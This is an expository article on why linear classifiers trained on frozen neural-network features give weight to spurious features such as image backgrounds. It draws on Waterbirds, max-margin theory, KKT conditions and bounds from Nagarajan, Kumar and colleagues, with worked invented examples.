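# Limits on making a linear classifier ignore spurious features when the representation is fixed

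## Frozen representations, linear classifiers and spurious features

Many classifiers put a small linear rule on top of a large neural network that was trained earlier, usually on other data. The network turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called features. The linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If training adjusts only these weights, the network's output is a *frozen representation*.

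A feature is *spurious* if it tracks the correct label only by accident of the training data. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that relies on grass will find most cows but can miss one on a beach. Ideally, a linear classifier would ignore spurious features, but several theorems since 2020 have shown that it often uses them, even when other features are enough to determine the label of every training example.

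Such a theorem shows that the weight on a spurious feature is nonzero. Whether the weight is large and whether accuracy falls once the correlation changes are separate questions. A nonzero weight may be tiny, and even a large weight on grass does no harm as long as cows still appear on grass.

### Birds on land and water

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study spurious features in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs labelled by species and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labelled "waterbirds", and all other birds are labelled "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

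The bird is the *core feature*, since its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest (other papers say "invariant" or "stable"). The background is the spurious feature. Label and background together sort the images into four groups, and Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give their sizes in the training set:

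| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

The two large groups, where background and label agree, are the *majority groups*. The other two are the *minority groups*.

### The encoder and the linear score

The *encoder* h is the part of the pretrained network that turns an image x into a feature vector z = h(x). The linear classifier computes the score w·z + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an intercept. It predicts y = +1 (waterbird) if the score is positive and y = −1 (landbird) if it is negative. The encoder is frozen, so only w and b depend on the new training data.

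Now suppose that the features divide neatly into a core part and a spurious part, z = [z_core, z_sp]. The weights divide the same way, and the score becomes

w_core·z_core + w_sp·z_sp + b.

A *clean classifier* is one with w_sp = 0. Swapping the lake for a forest then leaves its score exactly where it was.

The division into core and spurious coordinates is an idealisation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, assume it and call such a representation "disentangled". A real encoder produces hundreds of coordinates, and any of them may respond to both bird and background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that the core and spurious directions need not line up with the coordinate axes, because the training methods they study give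 equivalent results when the feature space is rotated. The directions do need to be perpendicular. In one of their examples the first coordinate is z_core = ±1, always equal to the label, and the second is z_core + z_sp, with z_sp = ±0.5. The second coordinate also always has the sign of the label, so training gives it weight, which makes the classifier depend on z_sp. Assuming disentanglement rules out this failure and makes the clean classifier easier to learn, so a proof that training still misses it is a stronger result.

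The most obvious reason to freeze the encoder is to save computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that fitting only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, which took them minutes on a single GPU even for large image models. One pretrained encoder can also be used for many tasks.

The representation often already contains the information about the core feature. A whole network trained on Waterbirds classified 73.8% of images correctly in its worst group, and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background, which is why refitting the last layer on data with balanced groups is a popular fix.

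Researchers also train linear classifiers, called *probes*, on frozen features to study a model's internal state. A probe might try to predict the gender of a tweet's author from the features that a language model computes for the tweet, and researchers take high accuracy as a sign that the features encode gender. The encoder must stay frozen because changing it would change the thing under study. The same algebra applies to probes, but the features swap roles. If the probe's target is gender, the gender features are core, and the features that carry, say, the tweet's sentiment are spurious.

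### Accuracy by group

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst. It is used because average accuracy can hide failure in a small group. A rule that looked only at the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (95%) correctly but get every image in the minority groups wrong.

Trained classifiers are less extreme, but their average and worst-group errors still differ widely. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) passed the Waterbirds images through a frozen encoder (a ResNet-18 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection), expanded its output into as many as 10,000 random features, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The best average test error was 4.2%, but the error in the worst group stayed near 44% however many random features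 they used, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. Training the whole network does not solve the problem either. In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a larger network and reached 100% training accuracy in every group and 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% test accuracy in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons other than the background. There are only 56 waterbirds on land to learn from, and groups in real data can differ in other ways, such as the share of wrong labels. The mix of species within a group also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports notable drops in worst-group accuracy for most existing methods on Waterbirds after a moderate change in the species that make up the minority group. Worst-group accuracy is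 relevant to whether the spurious feature causes harm, but it does not measure w_sp.

### Margins, and where training ends up

The usual way to fit w and b is to minimise the *logistic loss*, which for one example is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·z + b))).

The quantity y(w·z + b) is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further onto the correct side of zero. The loss shrinks as this quantity grows but never reaches zero.

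A training set is *linearly separable* if some w and b put every example on its correct side. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling any w and b that separate the examples always lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Training therefore drives the length of w, ‖w‖, towards infinity. Only the direction of w affects predictions, so the trained classifier's predictions depend on which direction w converges to.

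The answer involves the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. That distance is the smallest value of y(w·z + b)/‖w‖ over the training set. The *max-margin classifier* is the separating classifier with the largest margin, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. To find it, rescale w and b so that the nearest example scores exactly 1 on its correct side. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and making the margin large means making ‖w‖ small:

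minimise ‖w‖ subject to y(w·z + b) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Examples that meet the constraint with equality are called *margin points*. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting any other example leaves the solution unchanged.

Nothing in the logistic loss mentions margins. All the same, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on this loss, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step size, converges in direction to the max-margin classifier whenever the data are separable. After t steps the weights are

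w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ solves the max-margin problem and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The intuition is that an example's pull on the weights fades exponentially as its score grows, so that late in training only the nearest examples still pull. This result is the reason why theorems about margins say something about ordinary training.

Gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction very slowly. The gap in direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The theorem covers a score without an intercept. One can add an intercept by appending a constant 1 to every feature vector, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², which is a slightly different problem. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different limit. A penalty of fixed strength on ‖w‖ generally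 does too, although Soudry and colleagues recall an older result that the max-margin direction returns as the penalty shrinks to zero. That result is the relevant one for the frozen Waterbirds experiment, which used a tiny penalty and a fitting procedure other than plain gradient descent.

### Imperfect and perfect core features

A trained classifier might put weight on the background for one of two different reasons, depending on how well the core features predict the label.

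Suppose first that they predict it imperfectly, because the bird is blurred or half hidden. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate this with one core and one spurious feature, each equal to the label plus Gaussian noise. If the two noises are independent and the labels balanced, the most accurate rule on the training distribution takes the sign of

z_core/σ²_core + z_sp/σ²_sp,

where σ² is the variance of each noise (their appendix prints standard deviations where the variances belong). With both variances equal to 1, the core feature alone gives 84% accuracy and the two together 92%. Any method that aims at accuracy will use both. Reverse the correlation at test time, so that z_sp now centres on −y, and the combined rule drops to 50%, while the core feature alone would still give 84%. Explaining this takes no theorem. The spurious feature carried real information during training, and the classifier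 was right to use it by the only standard that training applied.

As the core noise shrinks to zero, the spurious term loses its influence and the best rule approaches the sign of z_core. In that limit, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so using the background cannot improve accuracy. If training still gives the background weight, it must be for some other reason. The theorems address this case.

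"Perfectly" can mean two things. Nagarajan and colleagues require the core features to give zero error in every setting where the classifier might be used, whereas Kumar and colleagues require only that they separate the training set, which is much easier to satisfy when there are more core features than examples. Waterbirds is a borderline case. Nagarajan and colleagues count it as perfect because the bird's shape determines the label. That is reasonable for the images, but less so for an encoder's representation of them. Even a network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested on birds against a plain grey background reached only 95.5% accuracy in its worst group. The spurious feature may therefore add some accuracy, and an experiment on Waterbirds can mix both reasons for using it.

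In the simplest perfect case the max-margin classifier is in fact clean. Let z_core = y, and let z_sp equal +B or −B, agreeing in sign with the label in most examples but not all. The data then occupy just four points, one for each group. With b = 0, which is optimal here by symmetry, the constraints are

w_core + B·w_sp ≥ 1 for the majority groups,

w_core − B·w_sp ≥ 1 for the minority groups.

A nonzero w_sp of either sign makes one of the two constraints harder to meet and forces w_core above 1, which increases the norm. The minimum-norm solution is therefore w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0. The strength of the correlation doesn't affect this solution, since a thousand copies of a majority point impose the same constraint as one.

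This no longer holds on data with more variety. Nagarajan and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, with the first five digits as one class and the other five as the second, and computed enough fixed random features to make the classes separable. They added a single two-valued spurious feature to these core features, as a stand-in for background colour, and reversed its relation to the label at test time. The accuracy of the max-margin classifier fell steadily as the spurious feature's correlation with the label in training rose from none to complete, although the core features separated the training set throughout. Perfect core features are evidently not enough to make the classifier ignore a spurious one. The explanation has to come from how the core features are spread out in space, since they have no spread in the four-point dataset.

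## Why the max-margin classifier uses a feature it does not need

Four training examples are enough to make the max-margin classifier use a spurious feature, as long as the core feature classifies some of them more easily than others. The dataset below is invented for illustration. Each pair gives the core feature first and the spurious feature second. The last two columns show the score multiplied by the label, so a positive number means a correct prediction.

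| Example | Label | Clean classifier, w = (1, 0) | Max-margin classifier, w = (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | + | 1 | 1 |
| (4, −2) | + | 4 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | − | 1 | 1 |
| (−4, 2) | − | 4 | 1 |
| (1, −2), not in training | + | 1 | −0.2 |

In Waterbirds terms, (1, 2) is a blurry waterbird on water and (4, −2) is an unmistakable waterbird on land. The sign of the core feature always gives the label. The best clean classifier is (1, 0), which has norm 1, so its margin is 1. The vector (0.4, 0.3) also gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side, but its norm is 0.5, so its margin is 2.

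No shorter vector would do. The negative examples impose the same two constraints as the positive ones:

w_core + 2w_sp ≥ 1,

4w_core − 2w_sp ≥ 1.

Multiplying these two inequalities by 0.8 and 0.2 and adding them gives 1.6w_core + 1.2w_sp ≥ 1. Since the vector (1.6, 1.2) has length 2, w must have length at least 0.5.

The max-margin classifier misclassifies a blurry waterbird on land, represented by the point (1, −2). The point's core and spurious values both occurred in training, but never together. The classifier gives it a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The clean classifier has half the margin but classifies the point correctly.

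All four combinations of label and background are equally frequent in this dataset, so a check for group imbalance would find nothing wrong. But among the blurry birds, the background always agrees with the label. The unmistakable birds score 4 under the clean classifier and need only 1, so the max-margin classifier gives up some of that surplus to raise the scores of the blurry birds.

In the square of points (±1, ±B) from the previous section, every bird is equally easy to recognise on either background, so no group has extra margin to give up and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Simple cases like this are a poor basis for generalising. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) remarks that the max-margin classifier seems to solve the paper's two-dimensional example, but is not guaranteed to succeed in a more general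 setting with noisy labels and scrambled features.

### Kumar, Tan and Sharma's lemma

The invented dataset is an instance of Lemma 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues. In the notation used here, the lemma makes four assumptions:

1. The encoder is frozen and its features are disentangled, z = [z_core, z_sp].
2. The core features separate the training labels: some w_core satisfies y(w_core·z_core) > 0 for every training example.
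3. The features are centred on zero and the classifier has no intercept.
4. Take the clean classifier with the largest margin, and look only at its margin points. On those points the spurious features separate the labels too: some unit vector ε satisfies y(ε·z_sp) > 0 for each of them.

The conclusion is that the max-margin classifier on all the features has w_sp ≠ 0.

The first two assumptions favour the clean classifier, and the third simplifies the algebra. Only the fourth brings in the spurious features. Kumar and colleagues call it spurious correlation, but it is not a correlation in the usual sense, because it concerns only the hardest examples (the margin points) rather than how often the spurious feature agrees with the label across the dataset. There may be few margin points, since Soudry and colleagues show that for almost every dataset there are no more of them than there are features.

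The lemma extends an earlier result by Nagarajan and colleagues, who assumed that the spurious feature takes only two values and is independent of the core features within each class. The lemma requires neither of these assumptions, nor their assumption about how the classifier's norm grows with the size of the dataset.

### Tilting the clean classifier

The proof starts from the best clean classifier and turns it slightly towards the spurious direction without changing its length. Let w_core be the weights of that classifier, scaled so that its margin points score exactly 1. For a small angle θ, define

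w_θ = [cos θ · w_core, sin θ · ‖w_core‖ · ε].

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the norm of w_θ is still ‖w_core‖. (Kumar and colleagues write α for cos θ.) Now write m for an example's old score on its correct side, y(w_core·z_core), and β for y(ε·z_sp), which is positive if the spurious features point the right way. The new score is

m cos θ + β‖w_core‖ sin θ.

For margin points, m = 1 and β > 0. The tilt reduces a point's margin by 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2 for small θ, and increases it by β‖w_core‖ sin θ, which is about β‖w_core‖θ. The increase is larger exactly when tan(θ/2) < β‖w_core‖, which holds for any small enough θ > 0.

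All other points have m > 1, but β may be negative, so the tilt can lower their scores. Because the training set is finite, these points have a smallest m, which is strictly above 1. If θ is small enough, all their scores therefore also stay above 1.

So some positive θ gives every training example a score above 1 without changing the norm, which means w_θ has a larger margin than the best clean classifier. The max-margin classifier has a margin at least as large as w_θ's, so it cannot be clean.

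In the invented dataset, ‖w_core‖ = 1. The blurry birds have m = 1 and β = 2, and the unmistakable ones have m = 4 and β = −2. As θ grows from zero, the blurry birds' score rises and the unmistakable birds' score falls until both equal 2 at tan θ = 3/4, an angle of about 37 degrees, which is the direction of (0.4, 0.3). Any further tilt would make the unmistakable birds the nearest examples and shrink the margin. The general proof shows only that the best angle is not zero.

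### The same result for probes and for task classifiers

Lemma 3.1 is about probes, for which the main-task features are spurious. For example, if the main task is to predict a person's profession, a gender probe can put weight on profession features even when the gender features alone predict gender perfectly.

Lemma B.1 swaps the roles of gender and profession, so the label is now profession. If the profession features separate the professions perfectly, and the gender features also separate them on the margin points of the best clean profession classifier, then the max-margin profession classifier uses gender. The proof is identical to the previous one.

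Neither lemma implies the other, because each concerns a different classifier with its own margin points. The people whose gender is hardest to read from the features need not be those whose profession is hardest to read. A representation might therefore produce a profession classifier that ignores gender, alongside a gender probe that uses profession. In that case, methods that use a probe to locate a concept and then delete it can damage a task classifier that never used the concept.

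### The exact condition

The fourth assumption of the lemma is sufficient for a nonzero spurious weight, but in general it is not necessary. A condition that is both follows from the standard optimality conditions of the max-margin problem, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The derivation below is not taken from a paper, although Soudry and colleagues state the KKT conditions that it starts from. A vector w that meets all the constraints is the max-margin solution exactly when

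w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ zᵢ,

where each *multiplier* αᵢ is at least zero, and is zero unless example i is a margin point. One can think of αᵢ as the strength with which example i pulls the weights towards its own correct side.

Apply this to the best clean classifier, [w_core, 0]. It already meets the constraints, so it is the max-margin solution exactly when its margin points have nonnegative multipliers that satisfy both

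Σ αᵢ yᵢ z_core,i = w_core

and

Σ αᵢ yᵢ z_sp,i = 0.

The margin points' contributions must sum to the clean weights in the core directions and to zero in the spurious directions.

If ε separates the margin points, then yᵢ(ε·z_sp,i) > 0 for each of them. The multipliers αᵢ cannot all be zero, because w_core is not zero. The lemma follows because ε·Σ αᵢ yᵢ z_sp,i is then positive, so Σ αᵢ yᵢ z_sp,i cannot be zero.

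In the square, each class has margin points on both backgrounds. Splitting the total multiplier weight equally between the majority and minority groups makes the core sum 1 and the spurious sum B/2 − B/2 = 0, so the clean classifier is optimal. In the invented dataset, the margin points of the clean classifier are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each has a spurious value of +2 when multiplied by its label, so with nonnegative multipliers the spurious sum is zero only if both multipliers are zero, and the clean classifier is not optimal.

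The assumption of no intercept does not matter much. A free intercept adds the constraint Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, but the two-line argument still works, even if the spurious features need their own offset to separate the margin points.

When z_core is a single number, the lemma's fourth assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. All margin points then have the same value of y·z_core, so any nonnegative multipliers with the right total reproduce w_core. It remains only to check whether some weighted average of the vectors yᵢ z_sp,i equals zero. By a standard separation theorem, no such average exists exactly when some ε has a positive product with all of these vectors, which is the fourth assumption.

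Kumar and colleagues prove this converse by contradiction in their appendix. Their proof considers only pairs of margin points that no ε can separate, which misses some cases when there are two or more spurious features. For example, three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can add up to zero. No ε then has a positive product with all three, although for each pair, some ε has a positive product with both. The averaging argument covers this case too, so the result stands.

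With more than one core feature, the multipliers have to reproduce a whole vector, which leaves less freedom to make the spurious pulls cancel. Another invented example has two core features followed by one spurious feature. The positive examples are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1), and the negative examples are their mirror images, (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −2, 1). The best clean classifier is (1, 1/2, 0), and all four examples are margin points. Each class has one example with each spurious value, so no ε separates the classes on that feature and the lemma does not apply.

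The contributions to the spurious weight still do not cancel. Reproducing the clean classifier's core weights requires a total multiplier of 1 on the pair (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), but only 1/4 on the other pair, so the spurious contributions sum to 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The max-margin classifier is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), with norm 1, compared with about 1.12 for the clean classifier. The examples with the weaker core signal have the larger total multiplier, so the spurious weight takes the sign that increases their margin.

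### Why the digits behaved differently from the square

The exact condition explains why accuracy fell in the digit experiment at the end of the previous section. For a spurious feature with values ±B, like the colour in that experiment, the condition reduces to requiring that the majority margin points have the same total multiplier as the minority margin points.

Nagarajan and colleagues chose each image's colour at random once its class was fixed, without regard to the shape of the digit. The multipliers of the clean classifier depend only on the core features and labels, so the colours have no influence on them. If the colour agrees with the label with probability p, the expected value of the spurious sum is

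(2p − 1) · B · Σ αᵢ.

This quantity is zero at p = 1/2 and rises linearly to its maximum at p = 1. It measures how far the clean classifier is from optimal, not the size of the final spurious weight, but it moves in the same direction as the accuracy loss that Nagarajan and colleagues observed.

Independence between colour and shape does not stop the classifier from using colour, because each digit image appears only once in training, in one colour. If every margin point also appeared in the other colour with the same label, as in the square, its multiplier could be split equally between the two copies, and the clean classifier would be optimal again.

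*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a condition under which training on edited images makes the max-margin classifier ignore the edited features. The edits change spurious features, for instance by replacing a background or removing a watermark, and keep the label. In Alavi's model, the core feature always has the same size and agrees with the label, while an edit gives a spurious feature a random sign. Each training example then has a pattern of +1s and −1s that records whether each edited feature agrees or disagrees with the label. If some weighted average of these patterns is zero, the max-margin classifier gives every edited feature a weight of exactly zero. This condition is met whenever one pattern and its exact opposite both occur. With random patterns, it is met with high probability once there are at least four times as many training examples as edited features.

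This is an instance of the exact condition. Every example has the same core score, so all of them are margin points and the multipliers can produce the cancellation. A spurious feature keeps a weight proportional to its size if no edit changes it and it always agrees with the label in training.

The same cancellation can also remove the core feature. Suppose an edit accidentally turns a waterbird into a landbird, but the image keeps its old label. The core feature then no longer separates the training set, but an untouched spurious feature still does. If a correct edit with the opposite pattern is also present, the two examples' contributions to the core feature's weight cancel, and Alavi shows that the max-margin classifier relies on the untouched spurious features alone. In a simulation, one such mistake among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient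 descent, when the classifier fitted the mistaken example.

### A nonzero weight can be harmless

Lemma 3.1 proves that w_sp is not zero. It does not give a lower bound on the size of w_sp, and it does not cover accuracy on any test set.

A nonzero weight on the spurious feature may have little effect, as a change to the first invented dataset shows. If the spurious values shrink from ±2 to ±0.1 and nothing else changes, the margin points are the same, the spurious feature still separates them, and the lemma still applies. The max-margin classifier is now about (0.990, 0.099), with a margin of 1.005 compared with 1 for the clean classifier. The blurry waterbird on land, now at (1, −0.1), scores 0.98, well on the correct side. With spurious values of ±s, the classifier gets this bird wrong only if s is greater than 1, the size of the bird's core feature.

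*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that the max-margin classifier can depend more on the spurious feature than on a perfect core feature. The theorem assumes a small enough minority group, a large enough scale for the spurious feature and enough input dimensions.

A weight of exactly zero, however, is rare when the features vary continuously. Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost every dataset the multipliers are unique and every margin point has a positive one. The core features therefore determine the multipliers of the best clean classifier. The requirement Σ αᵢ yᵢ z_sp,i = 0 is then one linear equation for each spurious feature, whose coefficients do not depend on the spurious features. Continuously distributed values satisfy such an equation with probability zero. The square and Alavi's model are exceptions because their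 core features repeat the same value, which allows many choices of multipliers.

This argument does not depend on a correlation between the spurious feature and the label, so it also applies to pure noise. If there are at least as many noise features as margin points, even the lemma's fourth assumption holds almost surely, because the margin points' noise vectors are then linearly independent and some ε gives each point the sign its label requires. A nonzero weight on a feature is therefore no evidence that the feature was correlated with the label in training.

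In later work, *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) assume the same frozen and disentangled features, and also that the max-margin classifier gives the spurious ones nonzero weight. They note that this loses no generality, since any spurious feature with zero weight can be left out. Their theorem concerns penalties that make the clean classifier preferable.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the weights that the max-margin classifier approaches on whitened features as the numbers of examples and noise features grow together. Whitening changes coordinates so that all features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In the paper's simulated data, the core feature is the label plus a little Gaussian noise, and the spurious feature is five times as large and agrees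 with the label 90% of the time. For these settings, the formula gives a core weight of about 0.97 and a small but nonzero spurious weight of about 0.004. Allowing for the difference in scale, the spurious feature typically contributes about a fiftieth as much to the score as the core feature does.

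## How large the spurious weight is, and how slowly training reduces it

A trained classifier can end up with a large spurious weight either because the max-margin classifier has one, or because training stops long before it gets near a max-margin classifier that doesn't rely on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the weight in both cases. They attribute a large weight in the max-margin classifier to *geometric skew*, meaning that core features alone need a larger weight norm to separate the whole training set than to separate the minority groups. They attribute slow training to *statistical skew*, a difference in group sizes.

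### Five constraints on an easy task

The theorems cover tasks on which a linear classifier ought to succeed. Five constraints define these tasks, and each one excludes a more obvious cause of failure:

1. The core features predict the label perfectly in every setting. Otherwise the spurious feature adds real information, and a classifier gains accuracy by using it.
2. The core features have the same distribution in training and at test time. Suppose the true boundary is at z_core = −0.5, but every training example has a value of ±2 or ±3. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, and a positive test example at −0.4 falls on the wrong side of it.
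3. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core features. If z_core + z_sp were instead 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, the max-margin classifier would weight the two features equally.
4. There is one spurious feature, and in training it takes only the values +B and −B. Many weak spurious features could add up to a perfect predictor.
5. The features are disentangled.

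The third constraint rules out the blurry birds from the previous section, whose background always agreed with the label. The four-point square satisfies all five constraints.

Breaking the fourth constraint can make a classifier rely heavily on spurious features. In one example, the data has one core feature and 10,000 spurious ones, all equal to ±1, and each spurious feature agrees with the label 55% of the time, independently of the others. With 1,000 training examples, a bound in the paper's appendix implies that the norm of the spurious weights is almost certainly at least five times that of the core weight. In a related experiment on handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues added an image channel whose pixels each matched the label with probability 0.55 or 0.60 in training and never at test time. Their network's accuracy fell to zero.

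They tested the fifth constraint by drawing a line through one colour channel of every training image, regardless of its label. Brightening the line at test time reduced the network's accuracy by at least about 27%. When they blanked out the rest of that channel, so that it contained only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy.

### What it costs to ignore the background

Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on the core features that scores every training example at least 1 on its correct side. Let w_min be the shortest one that does this for the minority groups alone. ‖w_min‖ cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, because the minority examples belong to the training set. Geometric skew is the gap between the two norms.

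Using the background can reduce the norm a classifier needs. If the spurious values are ±1 and w_sp = 1, the background alone gives each majority example the required score of 1. It lowers each minority example's score by 1, so the core features must contribute 2 on those examples, which the vector 2w_min does. The total norm is √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), compared with ‖w_all‖ for the clean classifier. If ‖w_all‖ = 25 and ‖w_min‖ = 1, using the background reduces the norm from 25 to about 2.2.

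This calculation assumes that w_min puts no majority example on the wrong side. The full theorem replaces w_min with a vector that satisfies this condition. On the image data that Nagarajan and colleagues tried, the two vectors had similar norms.

Write r for ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. Theorem 1, in its short form, states that the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

At r = 0.04, the spurious weight w_sp lies between 0.6 and 24. Even the lower bound is large enough to cause errors. Changing the background of a majority example lowers its score by 2w_sp, which is at least 1.2, so an example that scored exactly 1 drops to −0.2 or below and the classifier gets it wrong. The upper bound is too loose to be useful, because at w_sp = 1 the background alone already gives majority examples a score of 1.

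At r = 0.8, the bounds are −0.79 and 0.25, and only the upper bound is informative. In the full theorem, the upper bound applies to the absolute value of w_sp, so changing the background can lower a training example's score by at most 0.5, and every training example would stay on its correct side. The lower bound is positive only for r below 1/4, and the upper bound is less than 1 only for r above 1/2.

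Both proofs compare norms. For the upper bound, a positive w_sp forces the core features to score the minority at 1 + w_sp or more, which takes a norm of at least (1 + w_sp)‖w_min‖. This cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, because the clean classifier is always available. (If w_sp is negative, the same argument applies to the majority, which the theorem assumes is at least as hard to separate.)

For the lower bound, the background adds at most w_sp to any example's score, so the core features must supply at least 1 − w_sp everywhere, at a norm of at least (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖. This cannot exceed the norm of the shortcut classifier. Rearranging gives

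w_sp ≥ 1 − √(4r² + 1/‖w_all‖²).

When ‖w_all‖ is large, this bound is close to 1 − 2r, which is stronger than the published bound. With the norms of 25 and 1 above, it gives w_sp ≥ 0.91 rather than w_sp ≥ 0.6.

The short form of the theorem leaves out the term 1/‖w_all‖², so it can be wrong when the core features are strong. The full theorem includes a version of this term. Suppose every positive example is (10, 1) and every negative example is (−10, −1). There is no minority, so r = 0 and the short form requires w_sp ≥ 1. But the max-margin classifier is (10, 1)/101, with a spurious weight of about 0.01. The weight is small because ‖w_all‖ is only 0.1, so using the spurious feature can reduce the norm only slightly.

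A moderate skew does not always produce spurious weight. For example, suppose the positive examples are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), with the spurious feature last, and the negative examples are their mirror images. The max-margin classifier is then (1, 1, 0), which gives the spurious feature zero weight even though r is about 0.71.

### How correlation creates geometric skew

The strength of the correlation enters through the size of the minority, not as a term in Theorem 1, as the digit experiment illustrates. There, Nagarajan and colleagues turned each digit into 50,000 random features and set the artificial colour to ±100, about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. They also fitted max-margin classifiers to the core features alone, using training sets of different sizes, and found that the norm grew with the number of digits.

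Since they assigned the colours without regard to shape, the minority is a random sample of each class. A stronger correlation makes this sample smaller, which lowers ‖w_min‖ and therefore r. As the correlation approaches 1, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on the colour's contribution to the score approaches 1, the full score that a margin point needs. This agrees with the steady fall in accuracy they observed. They found similar results for two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset.

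The norm has been observed to grow, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) analyse linear classifiers with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. They find that the tails of the data distribution are important for worst-group accuracy. This is consistent with the suspicion, since the hardest examples determine the margin.

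In a smaller experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained max-margin classifiers to predict whether a person's obesity level was in a lower or higher group, using 20 features such as height, body weight and habits. One feature recorded whether the person used public transport. In the original data, this feature was almost uncorrelated with the label, the classifier's weight on it was 0.8% of the total norm, and the classifier made no test errors.

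They then selected a training set in which the transport feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The feature's weight rose to 12% of the norm. Test accuracy was 99.5% for people whose transport feature agreed with the label and 57.2% for the others. A spurious weight that is a small part of the norm can therefore still do serious harm, here presumably because many people were close to the decision boundary.

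### When training stops too early

In the four-point square, the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the background, the spurious feature, as long as the training set contains some minority examples. But when Nagarajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 2,048 examples from the square, the background's share of the weight norm seemed to settle above zero even after long training, and it settled higher for stronger correlations.

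An exact solution explains this. Let the spurious values be ±1, let p be the fraction of examples in the majority, and replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss, exp(−y(w·z)), which behaves similarly. The average loss is

p·exp(−(w_core + w_sp)) + (1 − p)·exp(−(w_core − w_sp)).

Now make the steps of gradient descent infinitely small, so that training follows a smooth path in time t (roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size). Write s for the majority's score, w_core + w_sp. It grows at the rate 2p·exp(−s), so exp(s) grows at the constant rate 2p. The minority's score, w_core − w_sp, behaves the same way with 1 − p in place of p. Starting from zero weights,

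w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt),

w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Adding and subtracting these equations gives both weights. The ratio w_sp/w_core falls very slowly:

| Majority share p | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 | t = one trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The experiment used a step size of 0.001, so t = 1,000 corresponds to about a million steps and t = 1,000,000 to about a billion. The logistic loss gives nearly the same numbers. For p = 0.9, the ratio at t = 1,000 is again about 0.17.

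At the start, all examples have the same loss and equal weight in the gradient, so the weights move in the direction of the average of y·z, which is (1, 2p − 1). For p = 0.9, the ratio of w_sp to the other weight therefore begins at 0.8. As w_sp grows, the majority's loss falls faster than the minority's, until the two groups' total gradients on w_sp cancel. This happens as w_sp approaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 for p = 0.9.

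In the exact solution for this example, the spurious weight never shrinks, and its ratio to w_core falls only because w_core keeps growing. Nagarajan and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that later training may eventually remove the spurious weight learned in the early steps.

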